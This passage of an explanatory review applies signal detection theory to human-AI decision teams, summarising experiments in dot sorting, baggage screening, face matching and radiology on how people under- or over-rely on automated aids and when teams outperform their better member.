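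As with the "both" and "either" rules for two equal detectors, a higher d′ does not guarantee fewer errors. In the example, the "either" rule and the coin flip are each correct in 88.7% of cases when signals and noise are equally common.

### Blue and orange dots

The participants, mostly students, sorted images of blue and orange dots by the dominant color. In each image, every dot had a 52% chance of being one color and a 48% chance of being the other. The cover story was that they were geologists sorting two strains of a mineral. After practice, each participant judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid, in an order that varied between participants, and learned after each answer whether it was right.

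The aid was simulated, with a d′ of 3 and an accuracy of 93%, which the participants knew. Its verdict appeared for one second before the image. In the first experiment, with 40 participants, a number beside the verdict showed how strong the aid's evidence was, such as "Orange 2.14". The second experiment, with 37 participants, left the number out. The third, with 36, restored it and added a running score, with five points for a right answer and minus five for a wrong one.

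The aid raised d′ by 0.48, 0.55 and 0.58 in the three experiments, or 0.54 overall. Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, but they would have been right 93% of the time if they had always followed the aid. All five more efficient strategies predicted clearly better performance than the participants achieved, and the coin flip predicted clearly worse performance. Probability matching came closest, with an average error of 0.11 and a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.22.

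Bartlett and McCarley therefore suggest probability matching as a rule of thumb for designers who know the operator's and the aid's d′. They don't conclude that people follow the aid in 93% of disagreements. Someone who did would have a far more lenient criterion after "orange" and a far stricter one after "blue" than the participants had.

### Half the best shift, or giving way at random

In the contingent criterion model, with "orange" counted as the signal, the participants' best criteria were about −1.19 after "orange" and +1.19 after "blue". Their estimated criteria were −0.54 and 0.60, so on average they shifted in the right direction about half as far as would have been best, much like the students without feedback in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment.

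This estimate assumes that people shift a criterion. Bartlett and McCarley also fitted a model of random deference, in which a participant who disagrees with the aid gives way with a probability that can vary between people but does not depend on how strong the participant's own impression is. The two models fitted about equally well. On a measure where lower is better and a difference of three to seven counts as considerable evidence, the criterion shift scored 2375 and random deference 2374. The "better member decides" strategy scored 2652 and the "either" rule 4120.

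One reason for the tie is that the models differ most when the aid is wrong, which happened on only about seven of each participant's 100 aided trials.

Bartlett and McCarley lean toward the criterion shift. Random deference fitted best when people's rates of deferring to the aid were spread evenly from never to always, and they think people are unlikely to be that inconsistent with one another. Under the criterion model, they argue, people were similarly cautious, since the 95% interval for the average criterion after "orange" ran only from −0.70 to −0.39. I find this argument weak, because an interval for an average is narrow whenever there are many participants. With the 108 people left after exclusions, individual criteria could still have a standard deviation of about 0.8, so some participants may have made the full shift and others none. Their other argument, that people also move their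 criteria too little without an aid, is stronger.

An experimenter could distinguish the two accounts by mixing easy and hard images, which would vary the strength of the person's own evidence, and checking whether people overrule the aid more often on the easy ones. Suppose the aid's answer is "blue" and the participant's criterion is therefore 0.6. A person who shifts a criterion always overrules the aid if the image gives an impression of 1.5 in favor of orange, and always follows it if the impression is only 0.3. A person who defers at random overrules the aid equally often in both cases.

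*Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) varied difficulty between groups instead. In two experiments, participants decided from numerical readings whether a signal was present, and the readings for signal and noise were easier to tell apart for one group than for the other. A mixture model, in which people choose at random on every trial between the strategies described by the criterion model and random deference, fitted the data better than either of those models alone.

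A mixture model includes both simpler models as special cases, so it can always fit the data at least as well as they do, and a better fit is evidence for it only after a correction for its extra flexibility. But the mixture is consistent with the earlier suggestion that Wiczorek and Meyer's students sometimes just repeated the poor aid's answer.

Training people to give a good aid more weight would correct a shift that is too small, but would not by itself stop them from switching between strategies. Switching does little harm when the aid is as good as the one in the dot experiments. With that aid, a person with d′ = 2 reaches a team d′ of 2.96 by making half the best shift and 3.00 by always obeying the aid. When the aid is less sensitive than the person, obeying it on some trials does real harm to the team's performance.

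### Graded output that people hardly use

Participants who saw the strength of the aid's evidence gained no more from the aid than those who saw only "orange" or "blue". The benefit was 0.07 smaller in the first experiment, where participants saw the strength as a number, than in the second, where they saw only the verdict, but the interval allows for an advantage of up to 0.27 from seeing the numbers. This limit is fairly loose, since even perfect use of the numbers would have added only about 0.31 to perfect use of the verdicts alone. The third experiment gives more reason to doubt that the numbers help much, because its participants also saw them and gained almost the same amount as those in the second.

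Participants could benefit from the numbers without doing difficult arithmetic. Bartlett and McCarley mention a simple rule: follow the aid when its number is high, and otherwise rely on your own judgment. In the example with d′ values of 2 and 3, a person who applied this rule with a cutoff of 0.5 would overrule the aid only in some of the 14% of cases below the cutoff. They would be right 95.6% of the time, with a d′ of 3.40, compared with 94.9% and 3.27 for the best possible use of a yes-or-no verdict.

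The participants may have ignored the numbers to save effort, as Bartlett and McCarley suggest, or they may not have known what a value like 2.14 meant, since the instructions explained only that higher numbers meant the aid was more likely to be right. If they didn't understand the values, a clearer format should have helped. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018) tested raw signal strengths, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios, verbal descriptions, and words combined with a position on a scale. Participants still used the aid very inefficiently in every format. Bartlett and McCarley published this work as *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*.

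Results from other tasks are mixed. In an experiment by Swanson (2010), reported in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, people searched for an abnormal "cell" among distorted polygons. Aids that could also answer "uncertain" helped more than a yes-or-no aid of the same sensitivity, but only as a trend. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that information about the automation's confidence did not help people decide when to accept its advice.

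Even where graded output leaves d′ unchanged, it can affect the criterion. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, participants compared pairs of photographs, most of which showed the same person. Those who saw only the system's verdict became much more willing to answer "match", and so missed more of the mismatches. Those who saw a similarity score did not show this strong shift, and were cautious about following the system when the score was close to its threshold. At a border, where the rare mismatch is a traveler with somebody else's passport, avoiding that shift could matter more than a small gain in d′.

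### Bags and faces

Sorting dots involves no search because every part of the image is equally informative, but a baggage screener may never look at the part of a bag that matters. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) repeated the comparison with a search task. Participants looked for a knife in color X-ray images, again with an aid that was right 93% of the time and gave only a verdict.

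Aided performance was now closest to the coin flip, the least efficient of the strategies. For the pair in the earlier example, this would be a large drop in d′, from 2.91 with probability matching to 2.42. The best use of the verdicts would give 3.27. Performance was similar across three experiments in which the researchers varied whether the verdict came before or after the image, how certain participants could be about what the target looked like, and how common targets were.

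Someone who has searched a bag and found no knife may disregard a correct alert because they feel they have checked the aid and proved it wrong. The comparison is also less exact here than with dots, because the predictions assume signal and noise distributions of equal spread, which Sterchi and colleagues did not find for baggage images. This could explain some of the difference between the two tasks.

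Aided people also fall well short of the best possible performance in face matching. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed five experiments in which people used a face-recognition system to help them decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Their performance was again closest to that predicted by the least efficient strategies, and was consistently worse than that of the system alone.

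These averages conceal large differences between people. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, 160 people did a similar task with a system that was right 95% of the time. The average aided participant was less accurate than the system, but 46.3% equalled or surpassed it. That figure includes anyone who just repeated the system's verdicts, so the share who improved on them may be smaller. People who said they trusted the system gained more from it and also seemed to accept more of its errors.

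*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reports that teams of a person and an aid were substantially less efficient than pairs of people. A general inability to combine two opinions therefore would not explain the poor results. However, two people can discuss a case, while the aid in these experiments gave only a verdict.

### Why efficiency falls as aids improve

Bartlett's thesis also compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time in the dot task. Aided sensitivity was higher with the two better aids, but performance was closest to the optimum with the 60% aid. The best strategy gives that aid almost no weight, so people who neglected it lost almost nothing.

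Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025; in print 2026), in *Leaving money on the table*, tested whether efficiency falls both when the aid becomes more reliable and when the person's own task becomes harder. The 127 participants did a signal detection task with and without an aid, and the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty varied between participants.

The study measured efficiency by comparing aided performance with that of an optimal strategy. Its supplement, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, defines this strategy as the optimal contingent criterion, treating both kinds of error as equally bad. For an aid that gives only verdicts, this standard is more reasonable than optimal weighting because a person could in principle reach it. The supplement also gives a short approximation by Meyer and Kuchar.

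Aided performance was below the optimum in every condition. It fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, and the loss of accuracy was substantial. Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues conclude that people fail to rely more on the aid when it improves or when they need it more.

A calculation shows that such a pattern can arise easily. It assumes that a person always moves their criterion by 0.5 in the direction of the aid's verdict, regardless of the aid's quality or the task's difficulty. It also assumes that signals and noise are equally common and that the person and the aid are both unbiased.

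| Person's d′ | Accuracy of the aid | Best shift | Best team d′ | Team d′ with a shift of 0.5 | Share of the best d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0.20 | 2.04 | 1.96 | 96% |
| 2 | 85% | 0.87 | 2.64 | 2.53 | 96% |
| 2 | 96% | 1.59 | 3.66 | 2.86 | 78% |
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 100% |
| 1 | 85% | 1.73 | 2.12 | 1.61 | 76% |
| 1 | 96% | 3.18 | 3.50 | 1.89 | 54% |

This person is nearly optimal with the worst aid but reaches only about half of the best d′ when an excellent aid meets a hard task. They are then right 83% of the time, but could be right 96% of the time by always following the aid. The person behaves the same way in every row, so efficiency can fall just because people adjust too little to the circumstances. The decline is therefore not evidence that people trust good aids less than poor ones, or that they become more stubborn when a task is hard.

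Real people adjust somewhat, as the earlier experiments on compliance and reliance showed. The near-optimal results with the 60% aid also show that people don't settle every disagreement by a coin flip regardless of the aid's quality. If they did, a person with an unaided d′ of 2 would drop to 1.17 with that aid. Anyone who defers at random must therefore do so less often when the aid is poor.

Designers may therefore waste part of the money they spend on a better aid. In the table, raising the aid's accuracy from 85% to 96% increases the best possible d′ for the person with d′ = 2 by 1.02, but it increases the d′ this person actually reaches by only 0.33.

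### Whether trained staff do better

Most of these participants were students or other volunteers with less than an hour's experience of the task. In the dot experiments they all received the same payment of ten Australian dollars, and the points in the third experiment made no detectable difference. A professional has more at stake and knows better how reliable their own judgment is, but also has more reason to be confident in it.

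People often ignore prompts in practice. *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver, 2012) reports that a computer system helped radiologists make fewer errors in reading mammograms, but that they ignored more than two-thirds of its prompts. As with the drivers who overruled some warnings, this alone is weak evidence of inefficiency, since many of the prompts may have been false.

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* compared certified screeners with students. Half of each group had an aid, which they could set to give no help, a general alert or a frame around the suspicious item. The aid helped the students but not the screeners. It never missed a gun or knife and erred only by raising false alarms or framing the wrong item, so if it was on and raised no alarm, the bag was harmless.

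The aid never missed a target, so ideal users could have gained a lot from it. They could have cleared every bag without an alert and judged the rest as usual. For an unbiased screener with a d′ of 2, and an aid that gave false alarms on a quarter of harmless bags, this alone would have cut the false-alarm rate from 16% to 4% and raised d′ to 2.75. But the screeners didn't know this about the aid, only that it might sometimes fail. Each condition also had only 15 people, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

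The screeners agreed with the aid more often than the students did, both when it gave an alert and when it did not. This may reflect only their greater skill, so it does not rule out the idea that experts neglect the aid. Anyone who is often right will often agree with an aid that is often right, even without looking at it. With this aid, a person who ignored it would agree with 74% of its alerts if their hit rate was 0.90 and their false-alarm rate 0.10, and with 68% if the rates were 0.80 and 0.20.

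The broadest evidence comes from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people in ten datasets. The people included dermatologists judging skin lesions, endoscopists looking for lesions in the bowel, and laypeople judging such things as deepfakes and online reviews. The AI was right in 77% of cases. People adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right and their own judgment was wrong, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

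People accepted 34% of the AI's good corrections and 20% of its bad ones. If they had deferred at random, the two rates would be about equal, so people seem to have some ability to tell when the AI is right, though not much. The AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in another 13%. These figures imply that people ended up with the right answer in about 52% of disagreements, hardly better than a coin flip. They would have been right in about 62% if they had always deferred to the AI.

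Berger and colleagues found the same reluctance to change an answer in all ten datasets, so professional training does not remove it. The dermatologists were also no more accurate when the AI explained its advice than when it did not. The size of the loss among professionals is less certain than its existence, because these figures are averages over very different tasks and most of the datasets did not involve professionals. Berger and colleagues also count correct answers without weighing misses against false alarms, so their count leaves out a good reason a dermatologist may have for refusing to call a suspicious mole harmless on an AI's advice.

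## When a team outperforms its better member, 2020 to 2026

A person can gain from an aid and still make more errors with it than the aid would make alone, in which case an organization that wanted the fewest errors would leave the decision to the aid. This seems to happen often. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Only about 30% outperformed their better member. Inefficient use of aids explains part of this, but for many pairs even perfect use would bring little gain.

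### The largest benefit an aid can bring

Meyer and Kuchar calculated how much a perfect user could gain from a yes-or-no aid. For each pair of sensitivities, they varied the aid's threshold to find the team's highest possible d′eff, assuming the person always used the best criteria for each threshold.

This takes a separate search for every pair, so they also looked for a shortcut. They started from the ceiling for two detectors that keep their full evidence, and subtracted a term for the information that the aid discards by giving only a verdict:

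d′eff ≈ √(d′_H² + d′_A² − 0.3 × d′_H × d′_A)

Here d′_H is the person's sensitivity and d′_A is the aid's. The best-fitting coefficient was 0.3024, and with it the formula accounted for 99.7% of the variance in the searched values. The table compares the formula's values with the searched values for four pairs.

| Person's d′ | Aid's d′ | Best d′eff by search | Formula | Real gain over the better member |
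|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.06 | 2.10 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.16 | 2.10 | 0.16 |

The gain is largest when the two members are about equally sensitive. An aid half as good as the person adds 8%, and a person half as good as the aid adds 3%.

The better member's own sensitivity accounts for most of the variation in d′eff, so despite the fit of 99.7%, the formula can be quite inaccurate about the small part that matters here, the gain over the better member. With a person's d′ of 1 and an aid's d′ of 2, it gives a gain of 0.10 when the real one is 0.06. It also treats the two members as interchangeable, although the team loses less when the weaker one, rather than the stronger, reduces its evidence to a verdict. And if the aid's d′ is less than 0.3 times the person's, the formula predicts that the team will do worse than the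 person alone, which is impossible if the person uses the aid perfectly. It works best as a quick estimate for members of similar ability.

### How much trust leaves room for a gain

Meyer and Kuchar then examined what happens when the person gives the aid the wrong weight. They measured trust as the ratio of the person's actual criterion shift to the optimal one. The next table shows which ratios let a team whose human member has d′ = 1 outperform its better member, if the aid is unbiased and signals and noise are equally common.

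| Aid's d′ | Best shift of each criterion | Best gain over the better member | Ratios that give any gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.08 | between 0 and 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.30 | any above 0 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.06 | above 0.70 |
| 3 | 2.64 | less than 0.01 | above 0.87 |

When the person and the aid are equally good, a person who ignores the aid performs at 1, and so does a person who always obeys it. A person who shifts their responses toward the aid's advice without always obeying it performs better.

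An aid with a d′ of 2 is right 84% of the time, so its verdict carries odds of 5.3 to 1. The person should overrule it only when their own evidence favors the other answer by more than that. A person who shifts their criterion by half the best amount overrules the aid at 2.3 to 1. When their evidence falls between those two odds, the aid is more often right, and the losses from overruling it outweigh the few corrections the person makes on stronger evidence. With a better aid, the person less often has strong enough evidence to correct it, and there is less room for error in the size of the shift. A weak aid's verdict should barely move the person's criterion, and someone who shifts more than about twice the best amount discards better evidence of their own.

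A person who trusts a weak aid too little loses at most the small gain it could have brought, and one who trusts an excellent aid too much loses at most the small gain their own judgment could have added. Someone who knew only whether they or the aid was better could therefore avoid doing worse than the better one alone by favouring it. People in the experiments described earlier tended to trust weak aids too much and excellent aids too little.

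The right amount of trust in an aid also changes when the aid's reliability changes. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment in which an AI system became less reliable over four blocks of cases. Of the 48 participants, 12.5% reported noticing the decline, and 37.5% mentioned lower reliability when asked directly whether the system had changed. Average trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03, but people who don't know that an aid has become worse can hardly work out how much less to rely on it.

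### When the person and the aid share evidence

All these figures assume conditional independence. If the two members' evidence has a correlation r within each kind of case, the formula given earlier for correlated evidence sets the ceiling. To reach it, the team has to weight the first member's evidence by d′₁ − r × d′₂ and the second member's by d′₂ − r × d′₁. A detector with d′ = 1 therefore adds nothing to one with d′ = 2 at a correlation of 0.5, because its weight is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. At higher correlations its weight becomes negative and the ceiling rises again, to 2.24 at r = 0.8, because the team can use the weaker detector's evidence to subtract some of the noise that both share. It is hard to imagine a screener doing this, since it would mean becoming less suspicious of a bag because the aid's score was high.

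Correlation also reduces how much a yes-or-no aid can add. For two detectors that each have d′ = 1, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the best possible d′eff with an unbiased verdict from 1.30 to about 1.12. In that case, the approximation formula gives more than twice the real gain.

Each detector misses 31% of signals. With a correlation of 0.5, both would miss 16% of signals, compared with 10% under conditional independence, and this difference would not stand out in the data. An analyst can estimate the overlap by comparing the person's unaided answers with the aid's on the same cases, separately for signals and noise.

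People may be able to allow for such overlap. In *Normative evidence weighing and accumulation in correlated environments*, participants saw pairs of stars and judged whether their source was on the left or the right of the screen. They adjusted for the correlation within the pairs almost as an ideal observer would, but slightly misjudged its strength. However, they could see both pieces of evidence side by side, while a radiologist sees only the AI's output and has to infer from experience which cases are difficult for both the AI and themselves.

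### Aids whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

When an aid reports its confidence, its metacognitive sensitivity matters as well as its accuracy. Metacognitive sensitivity is the degree to which a detector is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. One measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This is the area under an ROC curve (AUC) for telling right answers from wrong ones, instead of signals from noise. It ranges from 0.5, when confidence carries no information, to 1.

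Calibration, the match between an AI's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, differs from how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If an AI states 90% confidence when it is right 70% of the time, engineers can rescale its numbers afterwards, but rescaling doesn't help if the AI is equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, derived how much this property is worth. In the simplest version of their model, the person is right with probability c on every case. The person follows the AI whenever its confidence implies a better chance than c, and otherwise keeps their own answer. If the AI's overall accuracy is θ, the team's accuracy is

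c × [θ × Φ(k) + (1 − θ) × Φ(k + d)] + θ × [1 − Φ(k)]

with k = [logit(c) − logit(θ)] / d − d/2

where logit(p) is ln[p / (1 − p)] and d is the distance between the AI's average confidence when right and when wrong, in standard deviations on the logit scale. Φ(k) is the share of the AI's right answers that fall below the switching point, and Φ(k + d) is the share of its wrong answers that do. The first term covers the cases the person decides, and the second the cases in which the person correctly follows the AI.

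Li and Steyvers tested the idea on 110 people in five groups, each working with a different simulated AI. In each of 100 trials, participants watched a three-second animation of moving dots in four colors, named the most common color, and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's answer and confidence, could revise their own, and learned the right answer. The last column of the table applies the formula to each group's mean accuracy before advice.

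| AI's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The AI in the last row was no more accurate than the people it advised, yet it helped them more than three AIs that were right more often did. Its team scored 21 percentage points higher than either member alone. With the uninformative AI in the first row, the team scored only one point higher than the AI alone. Confidence gives no advantage if the person is guessing, because the person should then always follow the AI, so only the AI's accuracy matters.

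People came much closer to the model here than Bartlett and McCarley's dot-sorting participants came to the best use of graded output. Both groups had feedback, but here the AI's confidence appeared on the same 0 to 100 scale that participants used for their own, which probably made the two easier to compare. The formula is also a modest standard, because it ignores that people have some idea of when they are right.

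The best AIs in this experiment were also unusual. A confidence AUC of 0.99 means that low confidence marks nearly every wrong answer. By comparison, a detector with normally distributed evidence and d′ = 1, which is right 69% of the time in a yes-or-no task, has a confidence AUC of only about 0.66. More ordinary graded output may do little to improve a team's performance. In the face-matching experiments of *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, showing people how similar the AI found two faces made them rely on it more, including when it was wrong, and the team did not outperform the AI.

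### A proposed limit on what teams can gain

Guo and colleagues tried to prove when a team cannot outperform its better member. Their model covers any rule for combining two answers and two confidence ratings, but not discussion, in which people may arrive at an answer that neither had before. They assume that each member's evidence is normally distributed with equal spread, and they measure the overlap between members by the correlation of their errors, or how far they go wrong on the same cases. According to their theorem, a team can outperform its better member only if this correlation is below a threshold. For two equally accurate members not far above chance, the threshold roughly equals their accuracy. With K possible answers instead of two, they divide the threshold by √(K − 1).

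The test used recorded answers from people and AI models that had classified the same photographs, and a computer combined the answers. The larger data set had 145 people, 20 models and 16 categories, and the analysis covered 4,000 pairs of one person and one model. Predicted team accuracy correlated with actual accuracy at 0.94 and was off by 2.1 percentage points on average. The 2,153 pairs below the threshold were on average 4.2 points more accurate than their better member. The other 1,847 gained 0.3 points, not distinguishable from zero.

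These data support the practical advice to pair people with AI systems that make different mistakes, but the claim of impossibility conflicts with the ceiling for correlated evidence. For two equally sensitive detectors, that ceiling simplifies to d′ × √[2 / (1 + r)], which is above d′ for every correlation below 1. For example, two detectors with d′ = 1 and evidence correlated at 0.95 have errors that correlate at about 0.79, well over the threshold of 0.69. Pooling their evidence still raises d′ to 1.013, although that gain is too small to matter in practice.

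Another of Guo and colleagues' results caps the gain at the difference between the members' metacognitive sensitivities, so equally sensitive members should gain nothing. Yet two detectors with d′ = 1 and independent evidence have equal metacognitive sensitivity, and combining them can raise accuracy from 69% to 76%. Guo and colleagues also write that near-perfect members need almost uncorrelated errors, but their rule of thumb would put the threshold for such members close to 1. Until someone resolves these conflicts, the threshold is best treated as a rough guide to where gains become too small to measure.

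### Advice or independent judgments

People judge advice poorly, so Berger and colleagues compared giving advice with a procedure that doesn't require anyone to judge it. A person and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person, also unaided, breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues simulated this arrangement without new participants, using the unaided answers in their ten datasets. They tried all pairs of people on each case and compared the result with the recorded answers of people who had received advice. Independent judging was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. The second person was needed for 22% of cases in the task of classifying book reviews and 49% in the task of spotting fake hotel reviews.

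The difference comes from cases where the AI and the first person disagreed. When the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, while advised people switched to its answer 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer 47% of the time, while advised people did so 80% of the time. Because the AI was right in most disagreements, the second person gained more by accepting its correct answers more often than they lost by rejecting its wrong answers less often.

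This procedure is the same as a majority vote among two people and the AI, which makes it easy to see when it beats the AI alone. The final answer differs from the AI's only if both people disagree with it. If q is the accuracy of each person and all errors are independent, the team outperforms the AI as long as the AI's accuracy is below

q² / [q² + (1 − q)²]

A majority vote among an AI and two people who are each right 70% of the time can be more accurate than the AI alone if the AI's accuracy is no higher than 84%. For hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time, which lowers that limit to 52%. The AI was right 87% of the time, and the vote would be right only about 69% of the time.

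Across all datasets, the reported rates imply that the second person settled about 62% of disagreements correctly, the same share as if they had always sided with the AI. On average, the independent arrangement recovered the accuracy that people lose by rejecting good advice, but it hardly improved on the AI alone. In some datasets, however, the team did outperform the AI.

The comparison also gives independent judging more human labor. Suppose that two people and an AI are each right 75% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote is right in 84% of cases and needs the second person only in the 38% where the first person and the AI disagree. One person with normally distributed evidence who made perfect use of the AI's verdict would be right in 81%. The vote does better because the second person brings new evidence. A fairer test would use the same number of human judgments in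 both arrangements.

Berger and colleagues used signal detection theory to work out when taking advice should outperform voting. They treated correct advice as the signal, so a hit is accepting correct advice and a false alarm is accepting wrong advice. The average hit rate of 34% and false-alarm rate of 20% correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a criterion of 0.63, so people distinguished correct from wrong advice only weakly and were biased toward rejecting both. In the example with three members who are each 75% accurate, an unbiased person would need a d′ of 1.35 to match the vote.

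In the model, advice does better than independent judging when the AI is far more accurate than the people and they accept most of its advice. It can also do better when everyone is only moderately accurate, since a weak second person sets a low standard for comparison. The model correctly predicted the better method in 37 of 41 comparisons. In the 16 comparisons where the AI explained its answers, independent judging was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and less accurate in three, all on hotel reviews.

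The case for independent judging is strongest when people are competent and the AI is about as accurate as they are. People don't need to calibrate their trust in the AI, and Berger and colleagues add that those who judge every case unaided keep their skills. They suggest reserving tie-breaking for senior staff, because the arrangement did worse than AI advice when a poor performer broke the ties.

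The main reason to show people the AI's output as advice is that it can reduce their work. If somebody has to examine every case unaided, the AI saves that person no work, and at the observed rates 1,000 cases require between 1,220 and 1,490 human judgments. That is fewer than in a breast-screening program where two radiologists already read every image, but more than at an airport with one screener per bag. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* cites a randomized mammography trial in which AI support cut the reading workload by 44.3%, while cancer detection rose from 5.1 to 6.1 per 1,000 women. Advice can also show a person where to look, which a vote cannot do.

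### Measured teams in security and radiology

Few studies report how accurate the person, the aid and the team each are. The table compares Meyer and Kuchar's formula with four recent studies that do. The d′ values for stroke and intussusception come from average hit and false-alarm rates, and those for prostate cancer come from areas under the ROC curve, assuming normal distributions of equal spread.

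| Task | Person alone | Aid alone | Team | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subway bags, weakest aid | about 2 | 1.05 | 1.79 | 2.11 |
| Subway bags, middle aid | about 2 | 1.68 | 2.37 | 2.41 |
| Subway bags, best aid | about 2 | 2.56 | 2.84 | 3.00 |
| Stroke on MRI scans | 1.88 | 1.56 | 2.31 | 2.26 |
| Intussusception on X-rays | 0.74 | 1.81 | 1.42 | 1.85 |
| Prostate cancer on MRI scans | 1.68 | 2.29 | 1.95 | 2.62 |

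The subway figures come from Zhou (2026), *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, in which 18 students searched X-ray images for weapons and other forbidden items. Zhou reports that with a yes-or-no alarm the teams did 70%, 41% and 11% better than the three aids alone. When the aid is the weaker member, however, a team can beat it and still do worse than the human alone. This may be true of the team with the 70% gain, as Zhou puts its human member's unaided d′ at roughly 2. The study had no unaided condition to confirm that value, and only six students used each aid. Zhou also excluded a participant for being less accurate than the aid, which raises the team averages.

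With the best aid, a four-level alarm lowered the team's score to 1.87, far below the aid's own 2.56. The four-level alarm should have helped at least as much as a yes-or-no one, because it carries more information. Zhou suggests that the intermediate messages caused confusion when simply following the aid would have worked well.

*Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* (Jeong, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest gain over both members. Five readers, four of them residents, judged 250 brain scans with and without an AI that outlined suspected strokes, in randomly ordered sessions four weeks apart. With the AI, the readers' hit rate rose from 75% to 91% and their false-alarm rate from 11% to 16%. The AI alone found 94% of the strokes but raised a false alarm on half the other scans. The readers and the AI were about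 equally able to tell scans with strokes from those without, and the theory predicts the largest benefit in that case. The average result with the AI was close to what the formula predicts.

The individual readers' results fit the formula less closely. The first improved only from 2.35 to 2.40, although the formula allows 2.62. The fifth, a neuroradiologist, improved from 1.87 to 2.98, which exceeds even the ceiling of 2.43 for pooling full evidence by roughly two standard errors. Picking out the most improved of five readers exaggerates the result, but the outlines may well have helped this reader see strokes that a plain alert would not have revealed.

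With the other two medical aids, the AI was clearly the better member and the team fell short of it. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists read abdominal X-rays of 158 small children for intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. The AI found 82% of cases with a false-alarm rate of 18%. With its help, the radiologists cut their false-alarm rate from 23% to 7%, but their hit rate stayed just under 50%. They evidently used the AI's advice to rule out false alarms but seldom to change a negative reading to a positive one. Because the test is meant to decide who needs a confirmatory ultrasound, catching missed cases matters more than reducing false alarms.

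*AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* reports the same order with 61 readers. Their area under the curve rose from 0.882 to 0.916 with AI, while the AI alone reached 0.947. The formula puts the best possible team well above all three values, so these readers could have gained a good deal by giving the AI more weight, unless their errors overlapped strongly with the AI's.

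Radiologists working with AI sometimes outperform the AI alone. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a fracture study in which assisted radiologists were right in 97.6% of cases, while two AI products alone were right in about 92%. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* reports pooled hit rates of 89% for AI, 83% for unaided readers and 88% for aided readers, with false-alarm rates of 7% to 8%. These averages come from different sets of studies, and only three studies covered aided readers, so the averages are weak evidence of how much any one team gained.

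Test cases can also make the two members look more alike than they are in ordinary work. Jeong and colleagues chose mostly small or very recent strokes for their readers. Among all 3,986 patients, the original radiology reports had a hit rate of 98.4% and a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, giving a d′ of about 4.3, compared with about 1.8 for the AI. The panel that established the true diagnoses had seen the reports, which may make the reports look more accurate than they were, but the gap is wide enough that the AI could add little to overall sensitivity. The AI did mark 43 of the 54 strokes that the reports had missed, but it also marked 48% of the patients without a stroke. If radiologists had rechecked every scan that they had called clear and the AI had marked, about one recheck in five would have found a stroke.
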